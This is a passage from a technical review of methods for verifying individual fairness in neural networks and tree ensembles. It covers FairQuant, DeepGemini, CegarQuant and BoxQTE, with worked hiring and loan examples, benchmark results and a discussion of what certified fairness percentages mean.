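Each pass analyses the network at its original size, while DeepGemini's joined network has twice as many neurons. However, analysing the two members of a pair separately loses the connection between them. Suppose the hiring network gave gender a weight of 0 everywhere. It could not discriminate, but both passes would return [−0.2, 2.64], and FairQuant would still have to split the region until each piece contained only one decision. If the attributes were real-valued, an area around the hiring threshold would always remain undecided. A verifier that bounded the difference between the two outputs could prove this network fair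 immediately.

A protected attribute with three values needs three passes. Kim and colleagues use only two-valued protected attributes in the experiments: age in two groups, gender, and race as white or non-white.

### Choosing the cut

Like ReluVal, FairQuant chooses which attribute to cut by its influence, but it measures that influence across both groups. For each attribute, it bounds the gradient of the output separately for each group, averages the two results and multiplies the average by the width of the attribute's interval. It then halves the interval of the attribute with the largest product.

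Over the whole input space of the hiring network, the gradients for score and experience are the same as in the ReluVal example, because h1 is again always active and h2 unstable, for men as well as for women. With the full range of experience, Kim and colleagues obtain these influences:

| Attribute | Gradient | Width of interval | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview score | [0.4, 0.6] | 4 | 2.4 |
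| Experience | [−0.16, 0.24] | 5 | 1.2 |
| Gender | [−0.6, 0.1] | 0 | 0 |

FairQuant therefore splits the region along the score. Each pass fixes gender, which gives it width 0, so the rule never separates the two members of a pair.

Averaging makes no difference here, because the gradients are the same for both groups. It matters in the piece with scores from 1 to 3, where h2 is unstable for women but active for all men. The gradient for experience is [−0.16, 0.24] for women and exactly −0.16 for men, and the average is [−0.16, 0.04]. The experiments don't compare FairQuant with a version that uses a different rule, so they do not show how much averaging helps.

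### The hiring network in 23 regions

FairQuant keeps unfinished regions on a stack and always takes the most recent one, whereas DeepGemini takes the oldest. The table shows a run on whole-number inputs with no limit on the number of cuts, assuming that FairQuant examines the upper half of each split first and measures a gradient by its largest absolute value.

| Regions examined | Settled | Certified fair | Falsified | Undecided |
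|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | s = 4–5 is fair | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| 3–4 | s = 3 is fair | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| 5–11 | s = 2: e = 3 is fair, e = 4 and e = 5 are unfair | 63.3% | 6.7% | 30% |
| 12–16 | s = 1: e = 4 and e = 5 are fair, e = 3 is unfair | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| 17–18 | s = 2, e = 0–2 is fair | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 19–22 | s = 1: e = 1 and e = 2 are unfair | 80% | 16.7% | 3.3% |
| 23 | nothing | 80% | 16.7% | 3.3% |

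The first two rows match the worked example by Kim and colleagues. For scores 4 and 5, the women's outputs lie in [1.49, 2.65] and the men's in [1.0, 2.36], so the network hires everyone. This region contains 12 of the 30 pairs, or 40%. Score 3 adds six pairs. In the remaining region, with scores 1 and 2, experience has more influence than the score (0.16 × 5 = 0.8 against 0.6 × 1 = 0.6), so FairQuant cuts experience next.

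The worked example calculates these percentages by counting the values in each region, as whole-number attributes require. The published formula for a region's size gives different results because it multiplies the widths of the intervals. Under that formula, scores 4 and 5 together would count as a quarter of the input space and score 3 as nothing.

The last region contains only the pair with score 1 and no experience, in which the man's output is exactly 0. FairQuant's conditions all use strict inequalities, so this discriminatory pair stays undecided.

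Replacing U′ < 0 with U′ ≤ 0 would be just as sound, since the network rejects anyone whose output is 0. Region 19 contains everyone with score 1 and at most two years of experience, and all three pairs there are discriminatory. With the weaker inequality, FairQuant could falsify the whole region at once and skip the last four regions.

### Stopping at a counterexample

With real-valued attributes, some regions always straddle the threshold, so FairQuant needs a rule for when to stop splitting. It uses two limits on a region's depth, the number of splits that produced it. In the experiments, it never splits a region at depth 20, where each region covers about a millionth of the input space. From depth 15, it also draws up to ten random inputs from each undecided region and runs the network on each input and its counterpart. If it finds a discriminatory pair, it records a counterexample, leaves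 the region undecided and stops splitting it. Otherwise, it splits the region again.

In FairQuant, a real discriminatory pair prevents further splitting, whereas counterexamples usually lead to refinement. In CEGAR, a spurious counterexample leads to a refinement, and in DeepGemini, a real discriminatory pair leads to a split.

A discriminatory pair proves that no improvement in the bounds could certify the whole region. If ten random pairs are all fair, the whole region may be fair too, and the proof may have failed only because the bounds were too loose, so cutting the region is more likely to help. Ten samples find a discriminatory pair 99.9% of the time if half of the region's pairs are discriminatory, 65% of the time if a tenth are, and about 10% of the time if only one in a hundred is.

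Stopping at depth 15 rather than continuing to depth 20 avoids examining up to 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 smaller regions. The price is that any fair applicants in the region remain uncertified. The hiring network shows the effect on a small scale if sampling starts earlier and always finds a discriminatory pair where one exists:

| Sampling starts at depth | Regions examined | Certified fair | Falsified | Undecided |
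|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| 3 | 7 | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| 4 | 11 | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| 5 | 17 | 73.3% | 6.7% | 20% |
| never | 23 | 80% | 16.7% | 3.3% |

Starting at depth 2 avoids analyzing 18 of the 23 regions and still certifies three quarters of the fair pairs, but it falsifies nothing. A region with many discriminatory pairs is the most likely to contain pieces that are entirely unfair, but random samples are also most likely to hit a discriminatory pair there and end the search.

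### Bounds on the fairness score from both sides

Kim and colleagues prove that the certified and falsified rates are both lower bounds, on the shares of the input space that are really fair and really unfair. The true fairness score F therefore satisfies

certified rate ≤ F ≤ 1 − falsified rate.

The undecided rate is the difference between the upper and lower bounds on F. For the hiring network, the complete run shows that F lies between 80% and 83.3%. DeepGemini would provide only the lower bound of 80%, since it never proves that a region is unfair. FairQuant also provides an upper bound below 100% whenever it falsifies a region. Zhao and colleagues write that methods built on the idea behind DeepGemini and FairQuant can provide only lower bounds, which is true of DeepGemini but not of FairQuant.

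### Results on 32 networks

Kim and colleagues tested FairQuant on the 25 networks from the Fairify study and on seven larger ones that they trained on COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending. Each tool had 30 minutes per network on a computer with two processors and 4 GB of memory. The ICSE programme lists the code as available, functional and reusable.

| Data | Networks | Hidden neurons | Certified fair | Falsified | Undecided |
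|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 8 | 18–300 | 83.65–96.44% | 0% | 3.55–16.34% |
| German credit | 5 | 9–124 | 32.67–99.80% | 0% | 0.19–67.33% |
| Adult | 12 | 10–200 | 19.12–91.13% | 0% | 8.86–80.87% |
| COMPAS | 7 | 24–10,000 | 97.27–98.23% | 1.76–2.72% | 0% |

FairQuant found a discriminatory pair in each of the 32 networks, so none of them is completely fair. Fairify found such a pair in 20 of the 32. The next table compares the two tools on seven networks.

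| Network | Hidden neurons | Fairify: certified | Time | FairQuant: certified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM-6 | 18 | 69.41% | 12 min | 96.44% | 0.44 s |
| GC-3 | 9 | 2.98% | 8 min | 58.44% | 6.77 s |
| GC-4 | 10 | 99.00% | 4 min | 99.65% | 0.29 s |
| GC-5 | 124 | 0% | 30 min | 99.80% | 1.24 s |
| AC-5 | 128 | 0% | 33 min | 19.12% | 4 min |
| AC-12 | 45 | 0.02% | 30 min | 70.82% | 0.91 s |
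| compas-7 | 10,000 | 0% | out of memory | 97.59% | 101 s |

FairQuant certified more than Fairify on every network and was always faster. Much of this advantage comes from needing little computation per region. On GC-3, FairQuant stopped splitting 25,963 regions because it found a counterexample in each. A tree of binary splits with that many leaves has at least 51,925 regions, so FairQuant examined more than 7,600 regions per second. Each DeepGemini query to Marabou took between a fraction of a second and several minutes, although Kim and colleagues did not run DeepGemini on the networks they used to test FairQuant.

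The number of neurons is a poor predictor of the certified rate. FairQuant certified 58.44% of the input space for GC-3, which has nine hidden neurons, and 99.80% for GC-5, which has 124. GC-5 and GC-4 have the highest certified rates of the five credit networks and the lowest accuracy. They may give almost everyone the same decision, which would make them easy to certify.

FairQuant finished before the time limit on every network, so the depth limits determined how much remained undecided. On GC-3 it used less than half a percent of its 30 minutes. Kim and colleagues expect higher depth limits to improve the rates, but they report results for only one setting.

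Some undecided regions contain no known discriminatory pair. Each region that FairQuant abandons because of a counterexample covers at most 1/32,768 of the input space. On GC-5, it found nine counterexamples, so these regions cover at most 0.03% of the space, but 0.19% remained undecided. The rest must be in regions where FairQuant reached depth 20 without finding a discriminatory pair, and these may well be fair.

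Kim and colleagues also treat the number of counterexamples as a measure of accuracy. FairQuant found 71,012 on AC-5, while Fairify found none. But FairQuant records at most one for each undecided region it samples, so the number depends heavily on how finely it has divided the input space and does not measure how much discrimination there is.

### Why the falsified rate is usually zero

FairQuant falsified 0% of the input space on each of the 25 Bank, German credit and Adult networks. For AC-5, its bounds show only that the fairness score is at least 19.12%, and the counterexamples show that it is below 100%. A user cannot tell whether the network discriminates against a few applicants or most of them.

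The stopping rule is part of the reason, as in the hiring network when sampling starts early. The number of attributes also contributes. A region is wholly unfair only if it fits inside the part of the input space where the network accepts one group and rejects the other. The German credit networks have 19 unprotected attributes, so 20 cuts can halve each interval only about once. The resulting regions are a small share of the input space but still wide in almost every direction.

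The COMPAS networks differ in having only five unprotected attributes, which seem to take very few values. Each falsified rate equals the number of counterexamples divided by 624. For example, 17 counterexamples give 2.72% and 15 give 2.40%. Fairify's falsified rate for compas-1 also fits, since two counterexamples give 0.32%. The input space therefore appears to contain only 624 pairs. About ten halvings can separate that many, so FairQuant could certify or falsify every region before sampling began at depth 15.

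This weakens the evidence that FairQuant can handle large networks. A program could check all 624 pairs by running each network 1,248 times, which would probably take a few seconds even for compas-7 and would leave no pair undecided. On the other datasets, where checking every pair is impossible, the largest network had 300 hidden neurons. The experiments show that FairQuant can analyse a large network over a tiny input space and a small network over a huge one, but they do not test it on a large network with a huge input space.

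### The comparison with α,β-CROWN

Kim and colleagues also conclude that α,β-CROWN is not effective at certifying individual fairness, because it stopped at the first discriminatory pair and could not determine how much of the input space was fair. They do not report its running times or how many networks they tried it on.

This result is due more to the question than to the verifier. Every network in the study contains discriminatory pairs, so "not fair" was the correct answer for the whole input space, and α,β-CROWN found it quickly.

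α,β-CROWN could instead check individual regions for FairQuant, as Marabou does for DeepGemini. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) defines the verifier's task as proving F(x) > 0 for every input x in a box. If F is the hiring network's output and the box contains the women in a region, this is FairQuant's test for whether the network hires them all. Using −F tests whether it rejects them all. α,β-CROWN can also split boxes itself and process tens of thousands of them at once on a graphics processor. With its more precise bounds, it might certify more of the input space at the same depth, but Kim and colleagues did not test this combination.

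### Work since FairQuant

Several later methods try to make networks fairer instead of measuring how fair they are. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) introduces ProF, which changes a trained network's weights. For each chosen input, ProF bounds the outputs over a set of similar inputs and requires the whole range to lie on one side of the decision threshold. The paper proves that all inputs in the set then receive the same decision. This requirement resembles FairQuant's test for a fair region, but ProF imposes it as a condition on the new weights.

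Fayyazi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Counterexample-Guided Fairness Verification and Repair of Neural Networks*, use counterexamples to repair the network. Their tool, FaVeR, searches for highly sensitive neurons and adjusts their weights, guided by the discrimination it has found. In DeepGemini, a counterexample leads instead to a smaller region.

Zhang and Sun aim to keep a network fair throughout training. They start with small random weights, which make the network easy to verify. Fairify proved such networks fair on six datasets in 2.3 to 38.1 minutes. During training, they randomly change the protected attribute in the data so that the network should not learn to depend on it. But they prove only that the network is expected to remain fair after an update, and the proof relies on a linear approximation of how the update changes the output, so it would still be worthwhile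 to check the finished network with a tool such as FairQuant.

Other researchers have studied the discriminatory pairs. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) searches for them in Fairify's networks by steering inputs through different branches of the computation. Its test of single networks missed a pair in GC-4 that Fairify had found, and failing to find a pair does not prove that a network is fair. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) objects that verifiers such as Fairify cannot distinguish between counterexamples, so developers don't know which to address first. The same objection applies to the 71,012 pairs that FairQuant found in AC-5.

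A method more similar to FairQuant's loop measures group fairness, which compares how often a network favours each group rather than comparing individuals. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes it as a branch-and-bound method, developed by Boetius and colleagues in 2025, that repeatedly splits the input space and calculates lower and upper bounds on the probabilities involved.

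## How fast the refinement converges: the CegarQuant comparison

A method that certifies fairness by splitting regions can always split further, so its usefulness depends on how much work each improvement takes. Zhao and colleagues tested this on tree ensembles, models whose exact fairness score they could also calculate another way. They reduced DeepGemini and FairQuant to what they regard as the two methods' common core and called the result CegarQuant.

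CegarQuant is essentially DeepGemini's loop with a replaceable verifier. Only the verifier's query depends on the type of model. Unlike FairQuant, CegarQuant never records that a region is wholly unfair, and finding a counterexample never makes it stop splitting a region.

### Why a tree ensemble divides the input space into boxes

A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether an applicant's income is below 300, and ends at a leaf that holds a number. A boosted tree ensemble adds the numbers from all its trees and outputs yes if the sum is positive. Zhao and colleagues give an example with three trees for loan decisions. Income ranges from 0 to 1,000, race has five categories numbered 0 to 4, and age is a whole number from 0 to 100.

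| Tree | Applicant | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | race 0–1, income below 300 | −0.17 |
| 1 | race 0–1, income 300 or more | 0.85 |
| 1 | race 2–4 | −0.02 |
| 2 | income below 600, race 0–2 | 0.70 |
| 2 | income below 600, race 3–4 | 1.62 |
| 2 | income 600 or more, age below 50 | −0.19 |
| 2 | income 600 or more, age 50 or more | 1.75 |
| 3 | age below 50 | 0.72 |
| 3 | age 50 or more | −1.30 |

Each path through a tree limits every attribute to an interval, so the applicants who follow it form a box. Choosing one path from each tree and intersecting the three boxes gives a box in which the sum is constant. There are 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 combinations. No input satisfies half of them, and the boxes from the other 12 cover the whole input space without overlapping.

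The ensemble approves everyone under 50. For older applicants, the sums are:

| Income | Race 0–1 | Race 2 | Race 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 300 | −0.77 | −0.62 | 0.30 |
| 300 to 600 | 0.25 | −0.62 | 0.30 |
| 600 or more | 1.30 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Race can therefore change the decision for every applicant aged 50 or more with an income below 600. These applicants make up 30.3% of the input space, so the fairness score is 69.7%.

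Two cuts, at age 50 and income 600, would separate the fair applicants from the others exactly. But repeatedly halving the income range gives cuts at 500, 750, 625 and so on, never at 600. If income can take any real value, a method that only halves intervals always leaves a region that straddles the boundary at 600.

### BoxQTE

BoxQTE, Zhao and colleagues' method for tree ensembles, works directly with the boxes. It gives the SMT solver Z3 a formula with two copies of the ensemble, as Fairify does for networks, and adds variables that record which path each input takes through each tree. A solution gives a discriminatory pair and identifies the two boxes that contain it. Since the decision is constant in each box, BoxQTE can calculate from the boxes' edges which part of the first box has counterparts in the second. It then excludes the second box and uses Z3 to search for another that conflicts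 with the first. When none remains, BoxQTE has measured the unfair part of the first box exactly.

Let T be the size of the input space, C the total size of the boxes that BoxQTE has finished, and U the size of their unfair parts. The fairness score F then satisfies

(C − U)/T ≤ F ≤ 1 − U/T.

The distance between the bounds is 1 − C/T, the share of the input space that BoxQTE has not yet checked. In the loan example, the bounds are 49.5% and 100% after BoxQTE checks the boxes with ages below 50. The box with ages of at least 50, races 0–1 and incomes below 300 is wholly unfair, so checking it lowers the upper bound to 93.9%.

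BoxQTE examines large boxes first. In one run, the gap between the bounds after 250 seconds was 0.014 with this priority rule and 0.605 without it. However, the rule barely changed the average time to finish.

Because BoxQTE describes the unfair area, it can also draw examples from it. On a tree ensemble for credit data with a fairness score of 99.96%, it produced 999,987 discriminatory inputs in 32 seconds. The best of four testing tools found 1,930 in an hour, but those tools have access only to the model's outputs, while BoxQTE analyzes the trees directly.

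The number of boxes limits the method. An ensemble of 50 trees with eight leaves each has 8⁵⁰, or about 10⁴⁵, combinations of paths. Most are empty, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes typically grows exponentially with the size of the ensemble. *OC-space*, a paper on verifying tree ensembles in general, describes many verification tasks as searches through the possible combinations of tree outputs, and these searches take time linear or quadratic in the number of combinations.

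XCount, the tool presented in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026), avoids exact enumeration. It divides the input space into a grid at the trees' thresholds and estimates how many grid regions are sensitive, meaning that changing chosen attributes can change the output by more than a set amount. In the paper's tests, the estimate had to be within 10% of the true number with at least 90% probability. XCount solved 1,552 of 3,194 problems within 30 minutes each, and fewer than half of the problems with more than 400 thresholds. It counts large and small regions equally, so its result is not a fairness score. In the loan example, race matters in 6 of the 18 grid regions, or 33.3%, but these regions cover 30.3% of the input space.

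### The 25 settings

Zhao and colleagues trained ensembles of 50 trees, each at most three levels deep, on five datasets. These were the Adult, Bank, COMPAS and German credit data and LSAC, a dataset on law students. They compared BoxQTE with three versions of CegarQuant:

- *Random* halves the interval of a randomly chosen unprotected attribute.
- *Node* cuts at a threshold taken from a random node of the ensemble, and abandons a region when no threshold is left inside it.
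- *Node + random* cuts at thresholds while it can and then halves intervals at random.

Each run had a time limit of 600 seconds and could use up to 17 parallel tasks. In 15 of the 25 settings, two inputs could also differ in their numerical unprotected attributes by up to 10% of each attribute's range. Five of these 15 had no protected attribute and so tested robustness over the whole input space.

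| | BoxQTE | Random | Node | Node + random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished, fairness without tolerance (10) | 10 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Finished, fairness with tolerance (10) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Finished, robustness with tolerance (5) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average time | 131 s | 495 s | 228 s | 499 s |
| Average final gap | 0 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

In the ten settings without tolerance, refinement can compete with BoxQTE if it cuts in the right places. In three of them, the ensembles were completely fair, and every method proved it in less than 0.1 seconds, perhaps because the trees never test the protected attribute. Of the other seven, the random version finished only the two COMPAS settings. The node version finished six and was faster than BoxQTE on three of them, taking 5 seconds instead of 34 in one case.

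Adding random cuts to the node version made it finish less often. Without tolerance, a region that contains no unprotected threshold is either entirely fair or entirely unfair, so the node version can stop there with the exact score. The combined version keeps halving the unfair regions until time runs out, even though nothing in them can be certified.

### What the gap measures

Zhao and colleagues define the gap as zero for a finished run and otherwise as the upper bound minus the lower bound. They do not say what upper bound they used for CegarQuant, which calculates only a lower one. The results fit an upper bound of 1:

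| Setting without tolerance | True score | Share really unfair | Gap, random | Gap, node + random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, age | 99.64% | 0.0036 | 0.39 | below 0.01 |
| Bank, age | 91.83% | 0.0817 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| Credit, age | 99.96% | 0.0004 | 0.02 | 0 (finished) |
| Credit, gender | 97.81% | 0.0219 | 0.52 | 0.04 |

On the Bank data, the combined version certified essentially every fair input. Its remaining gap of 0.08 consists of applicants whom the ensemble treats unfairly, so further refinement could not reduce it. BoxQTE's gap measures what the method has left undecided, but CegarQuant's also includes the inputs treated unfairly, so the averages in the comparison overstate CegarQuant's uncertainty. Even so, the random version's gaps of 0.39, 0.52 and 0.64 are mostly fair inputs that it failed to certify.

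Zhao and colleagues report no exact scores for the settings with tolerance, so it is unclear how much of each gap consists of real violations. On COMPAS, the three versions cut in different places but all ended with gaps between 0.18 and 0.21, so most of that gap may be real violations. On the Adult data, the gaps ranged from 0.34 to 1.00, so at least some versions missed a large part of the fair inputs.

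### Why tolerance defeats the cuts at thresholds

Tolerance moves the edges of the unfair area away from the trees' thresholds. Suppose incomes and ages in the loan example may differ by up to 5. A 60-year-old of race 0 with an income of 602 gets a loan, but a 60-year-old of race 2 with an income of 598 does not. Discrimination now extends to incomes just above 600 and, similarly, to ages just below 50.

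If the node version cuts only income and age, it ends with six regions, separated at incomes 300 and 600 and age 50. Each region contains at least one applicant with a conflicting counterpart, sometimes only in a corner, so the node version certifies nothing, although about two thirds of the input space is fair. The same thing probably happened on the Adult data, where the node version ran out of thresholds after about 193 seconds with gaps of 0.99 to 1.00. The random version did better there, with gaps of 0.52 to 0.67 for fairness, because its cuts can approach an edge anywhere.

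### Does refinement give only lower bounds?

FairQuant's falsified rate already provides an upper bound, although Zhao and colleagues present the lack of one as a limitation of the whole approach. CegarQuant could also obtain an upper bound with a second query. If the protected attribute has two values and there is no tolerance, the verifier can look for a pair that receives the same decision. If no such pair exists, the whole region is unfair, and CegarQuant could subtract the region from the upper bound and stop cutting it.

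The branch-and-bound method for group fairness, which also computes upper and lower bounds, works for other probabilities too, such as the probability that a network's output is unsafe. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) proves that, under mild conditions, the method eventually reaches an answer. On a robustness problem for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, the method took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool.

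### An estimate of the slowdown

In the experiments, CegarQuant's lower bound rose quickly and then slowed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that repeated cuts make the regions too small to add much to the score. They give no rate. The rough estimate below comes from simple geometry and is not a published result.

Suppose that d unprotected attributes affect the decision, that the verifier always gives the right answer for a region, and that the method halves the attributes' ranges in turn. Suppose also that a smooth surface separates the fair inputs from the unfair ones. If each region's side is a fraction h of the attribute's range, the surface passes through about c/h^(d−1) regions, for some constant c. These regions are undecided, and each has volume h^d, so their total volume is about c·h. Halving that volume means halving h, which multiplies the number of undecided regions by 2^(d−1).

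A method that also splits wholly unfair regions needs more queries, because these regions fill a volume rather than lie along a surface. Their number grows in proportion to 1/h^d, so each halving of h multiplies the queries by about 2^d.

| Relevant attributes | Reduction in undecided volume | Queries, cutting only at the surface | Queries, also cutting wholly unfair regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | by half | × 4 | × 8 |
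| 3 | from 8% to 1% | × 64 | × 512 |
| 6 | by half | × 32 | × 64 |
| 6 | from 8% to 1% | × 32,768 | × 262,144 |

The hiring network with real-valued attributes has d = 2, so the factors should be 2 and 4. Its true fairness score is 84.4%. Dividing each attribute's range into equal intervals gives these exact counts:

| Intervals per attribute | Certified fair | Regions with fair and unfair inputs | Regions with any unfair inputs |
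|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 68.8% | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 76.6% | 10 | 15 |
| 16 | 80.5% | 20 | 50 |
| 32 | 82.4% | 40 | 180 |
| 64 | 83.4% | 80 | 680 |

Each row halves the distance to the true score. From one row to the next, a method that recognises wholly unfair regions has to cut twice as many regions. In the last column, DeepGemini has to cut every region, and the number it cuts grows by a factor that rises from 3 to 3.8, approaching 4.

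The estimate is too pessimistic if the surface runs parallel to the axes. One cut at the right threshold then removes the whole edge, as in the loan example. Even if the cuts only approach the threshold, a rule that keeps choosing the right attribute needs about the same number of queries for each halving. Attributes that do not affect the decision do not count towards d if the rule never splits on them. Random splitting also cuts these irrelevant attributes, and each such cut doubles the number of regions without making any of them closer to uniform.

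Imprecise bounds such as FairQuant's leave a wider undecided band around the surface. But the error of interval bounds shrinks in proportion to the width of the region, so the band narrows in the same proportion and the factor stays the same.

### What carries over to neural networks

BoxQTE's success is weak evidence about neural networks, because they have no boxes with constant output. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many pieces, but their edges are usually slanted and the output varies within each piece. Computing the exact share of inputs with a given property is also hard in general. Boetius and colleagues cite a proof that it is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

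CegarQuant's failures are not a direct test of FairQuant either, because CegarQuant called Z3 for every region, whereas FairQuant uses fast interval bounds and stops refining undecided regions at a fixed depth.

The geometric slowdown applies to networks at least as much as to trees, because a network has no list of thresholds at which to cut. Kim and colleagues suggest higher depth limits, which should improve FairQuant's results, but the added running time depends on how many attributes matter. On the German credit network GC-3, FairQuant left 41.55% undecided after 6.77 seconds. If all 19 unprotected attributes mattered equally, halving that share would multiply the running time by about 2¹⁸, to about 20 days. Probably far fewer of them matter, and the estimate may be inaccurate for regions this large. Hardware that made the verifier a thousand times faster could let it halve the undecided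 share about five more times with three relevant attributes, but only twice with six.

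## What a certified fairness percentage tells its user

Even an exact fairness score can mislead, because it measures a share of possible inputs rather than a share of people. The German credit networks accept more than 435 trillion combinations of attributes, over 50,000 for every person alive. Each combination counts equally toward the score, including the many that describe nobody. For example, a box with separate intervals for age and years in the current job includes 20-year-olds who have held the same job for 30 years.

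### Volume and population

The hiring network's fairness percentage, 80%, is calculated as if all 30 pairs were equally common. All six discriminatory pairs have interview scores of 1 or 2, so the share of real applicants whom the network treats fairly depends on how many score that low. The table assumes that scores 1 and 2 are equally common, and that all levels of experience are equally common.

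| Applicants with score 1 or 2 | Applicants treated fairly |
|---|---|
| 10% | 95% |
| 40% (all scores equally common) | 80% |
| 80% | 60% |
| 100% | 50% |

If every applicant had score 1 and at most three years of experience, the network would treat nobody fairly. A fairness percentage of 100% holds for any mix of applicants, but a percentage between 0% and 100% depends on the mix.

The difference can be large in practice. For networks from the Fairify and FairQuant studies, *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* reports the share of people in the dataset for whom changing the protected attribute can change the decision, and the same share among 100,000 random points of the input space.

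| Data, protected attribute | Unfair share of the dataset | Unfair share of random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, age | 44.86% | 10.94% |
| Adult, age | 21.64% | 3.65% |
| COMPAS, race | 8.77% | 2.73% |
| German credit, gender | 2.60% | 7.43% |
| Bank, age | 1.12% | 6.67% |

The random inputs understate the discrimination in the data by a factor of four for age on COMPAS and overstate it by a factor of six for the Bank network.

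Kim and colleagues reply that FairQuant can also use non-uniform distributions. The proofs for individual regions stay the same, and the tool only has to add up the regions' probabilities instead of their sizes. *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models Using Formal Verification* (2023) similarly calculates fairness metrics by integrating a probability density over pieces of the input space.

The search may need to change as well. If 80% of applicants have score 1 or 2, the regions with scores 3 to 5, which FairQuant certifies first, contain only 20% of the applicants, rather than the 60% they would contain if all five scores were equally common. A limit on the number of cuts can also leave undecided a region that is tiny in volume but contains many people. The user needs a joint distribution of all the attributes too, which is hard to estimate when there are 20 of them. Treating the attributes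 as independent would again count impossible applicants, such as 20-year-olds with 30 years in the same job.

### Discrimination through proxies

Individual fairness concerns only the attributes the user designates as protected. A network that does not take race as an input always scores 100% for race, but it can still disadvantage a racial group through a correlated attribute, known as a proxy.

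Suppose a network takes as input only an applicant's district and interview score from 1 to 5. It selects northern applicants who score at least 3 and southern applicants who score 5. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants, and the five scores are equally common in both groups and both districts. The network therefore selects 60% of northern applicants and 20% of southern ones.

| | Live in the north | Live in the south | Hired |
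|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 20 | 48 + 4 = 52 |
| Group B | 20 | 80 | 12 + 16 = 28 |

Group A gets almost twice as many jobs with the same interview scores, and the fairness score is 100%.

A user who suspects that the district is a proxy for a sensitive attribute can treat it as protected too, as Urban and colleagues suggest for ZIP codes. The certified percentage then falls to 60%, because the district decides the outcome for everyone who scores 3 or 4. But Zhang and Sun note that complex correlations make it hard to separate sensitive attributes from the rest, and protecting every correlated attribute could leave the network with nothing to base a decision on.

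The definition guarantees only that, within a certified region, changing an applicant's protected attribute and nothing else would not change the decision. This holds for every possible applicant in the region, including those unlike anyone in the training data, and does not depend on agreement about which decisions are correct.

### Small differences and confident decisions

The definition is also narrow because it compares two people only if all their unprotected attributes are identical. A woman and a man whose experience differs by a month fall outside it. Athavale and colleagues allow such differences, and they treat global robustness and fairness as one kind of property over pairs of inputs x and x′:

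if x and x′ are similar, and the network's confidence in its decision for x is above κ, then x and x′ receive the same decision.

For robustness, "similar" means that no attribute differs by more than its tolerance. For fairness, the protected attributes must differ and the others must stay within their tolerances.

If there are several protected attributes, the formula requires the two people being compared to differ in all of them. A network that accepted only white men and non-white women would pass, because any two people who differ in both race and gender would get the same decision. Zhao and colleagues require only one protected attribute to differ, so this network would fail under their definition.

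Without the confidence condition, almost no useful network could pass. Suppose a network ignores gender and hires anyone for whom 0.6s − 0.16e is above 0, where s is the applicant's score and e is years of experience. If two applicants both have a score of 1, a woman with 3.7 years of experience gets an output of 0.008 and is hired, while a man with 3.8 years gets −0.008 and is not. With a tolerance of 0.1 years, they are a counterexample to fairness even though gender had no effect on either output.

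A smaller tolerance does not help, because any continuous path from an accepted applicant to a rejected one crosses the decision boundary, where arbitrarily similar applicants receive different decisions. Only networks whose decision never changes with a continuous attribute can pass.

The confidence threshold removes these counterexamples because networks are least confident near the boundary. The softmax function turns the class outputs into probabilities, and the largest is the confidence. With two classes whose outputs differ by d, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−|d|)). If we take the network's output as d, the confidence is about 50.2% for both the woman and the man. A threshold of 60% requires |d| to be above 0.405. A difference of a tenth of a year changes d by only 0.016, which is too little to reverse any decision that meets the threshold.

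But the threshold can also hide real discrimination. Zhao and colleagues define a fairness score that counts only inputs with confidence above κ. For the original hiring network, with identical unprotected attributes, it gives these results:

| Confidence threshold | Applicants counted | Share treated fairly |
|---|---|---|
| none | 60 | 80% |
| 60% | 46 | 93.5% |
| 64% | 41 | 100% |

The six discriminatory pairs remain, and a man rejected in one of them is still rejected, even though the network's confidence is low. The score also depends on the scale of the network's output. Multiplying the output by 10 changes no decisions but raises the network's confidence, which lowers the score at a 64% threshold from 100% to 82.5%.

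Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that a network with low confidence can pass vacuously, and one of their own results may be an example. They report that their German credit network is robust for all input distances at a confidence of at least 75%, but has counterexamples at thresholds below 70%. If "all" includes distances large enough to link any two applicants, a single decision above 75% confidence would mean that every applicant gets the same decision. The counterexamples show that the network makes both decisions, so in that case its confidence could never exceed 75%.

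### What approximating the confidence costs

Marabou handles only piecewise linear functions, and softmax is not one. Athavale and colleagues replace it with an approximation built from maximums and 35 straight segments. For n classes, the approximate confidence can fall below the true one by at most

(n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)² + 2δ,

where δ is the largest error of the segments. The first term is 0 for two classes, 0.172 for three and 0.333 for five.

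To certify a network at threshold κ, the verifier has to subtract this error from κ and check all decisions above the resulting lower threshold. The proofs remain sound, provided that the approximate confidence is above 50%. With three classes, this rules out certifying thresholds below about 67%. However, a counterexample may be spurious, because its true confidence may lie below κ.

Athavale and colleagues certified the three-class COMPAS network as fair with respect to ethnicity for confidence above 99.9%. The counterexample they found had a true confidence of 96.9%, so the range from 96.9% to 99.9% remains undecided. Their calculation subtracts 0.171, but it leaves out the error of the segments, which can reach 0.005 in their implementation. Under their own formula, the amount subtracted should be about 0.182.

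A more precise approximation can settle some of these cases. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) compares a new tool, TwoSafe, with the older one on confidence-based robustness. Whenever TwoSafe proved the property and the older tool reported a counterexample, manual inspection showed the counterexample was spurious.

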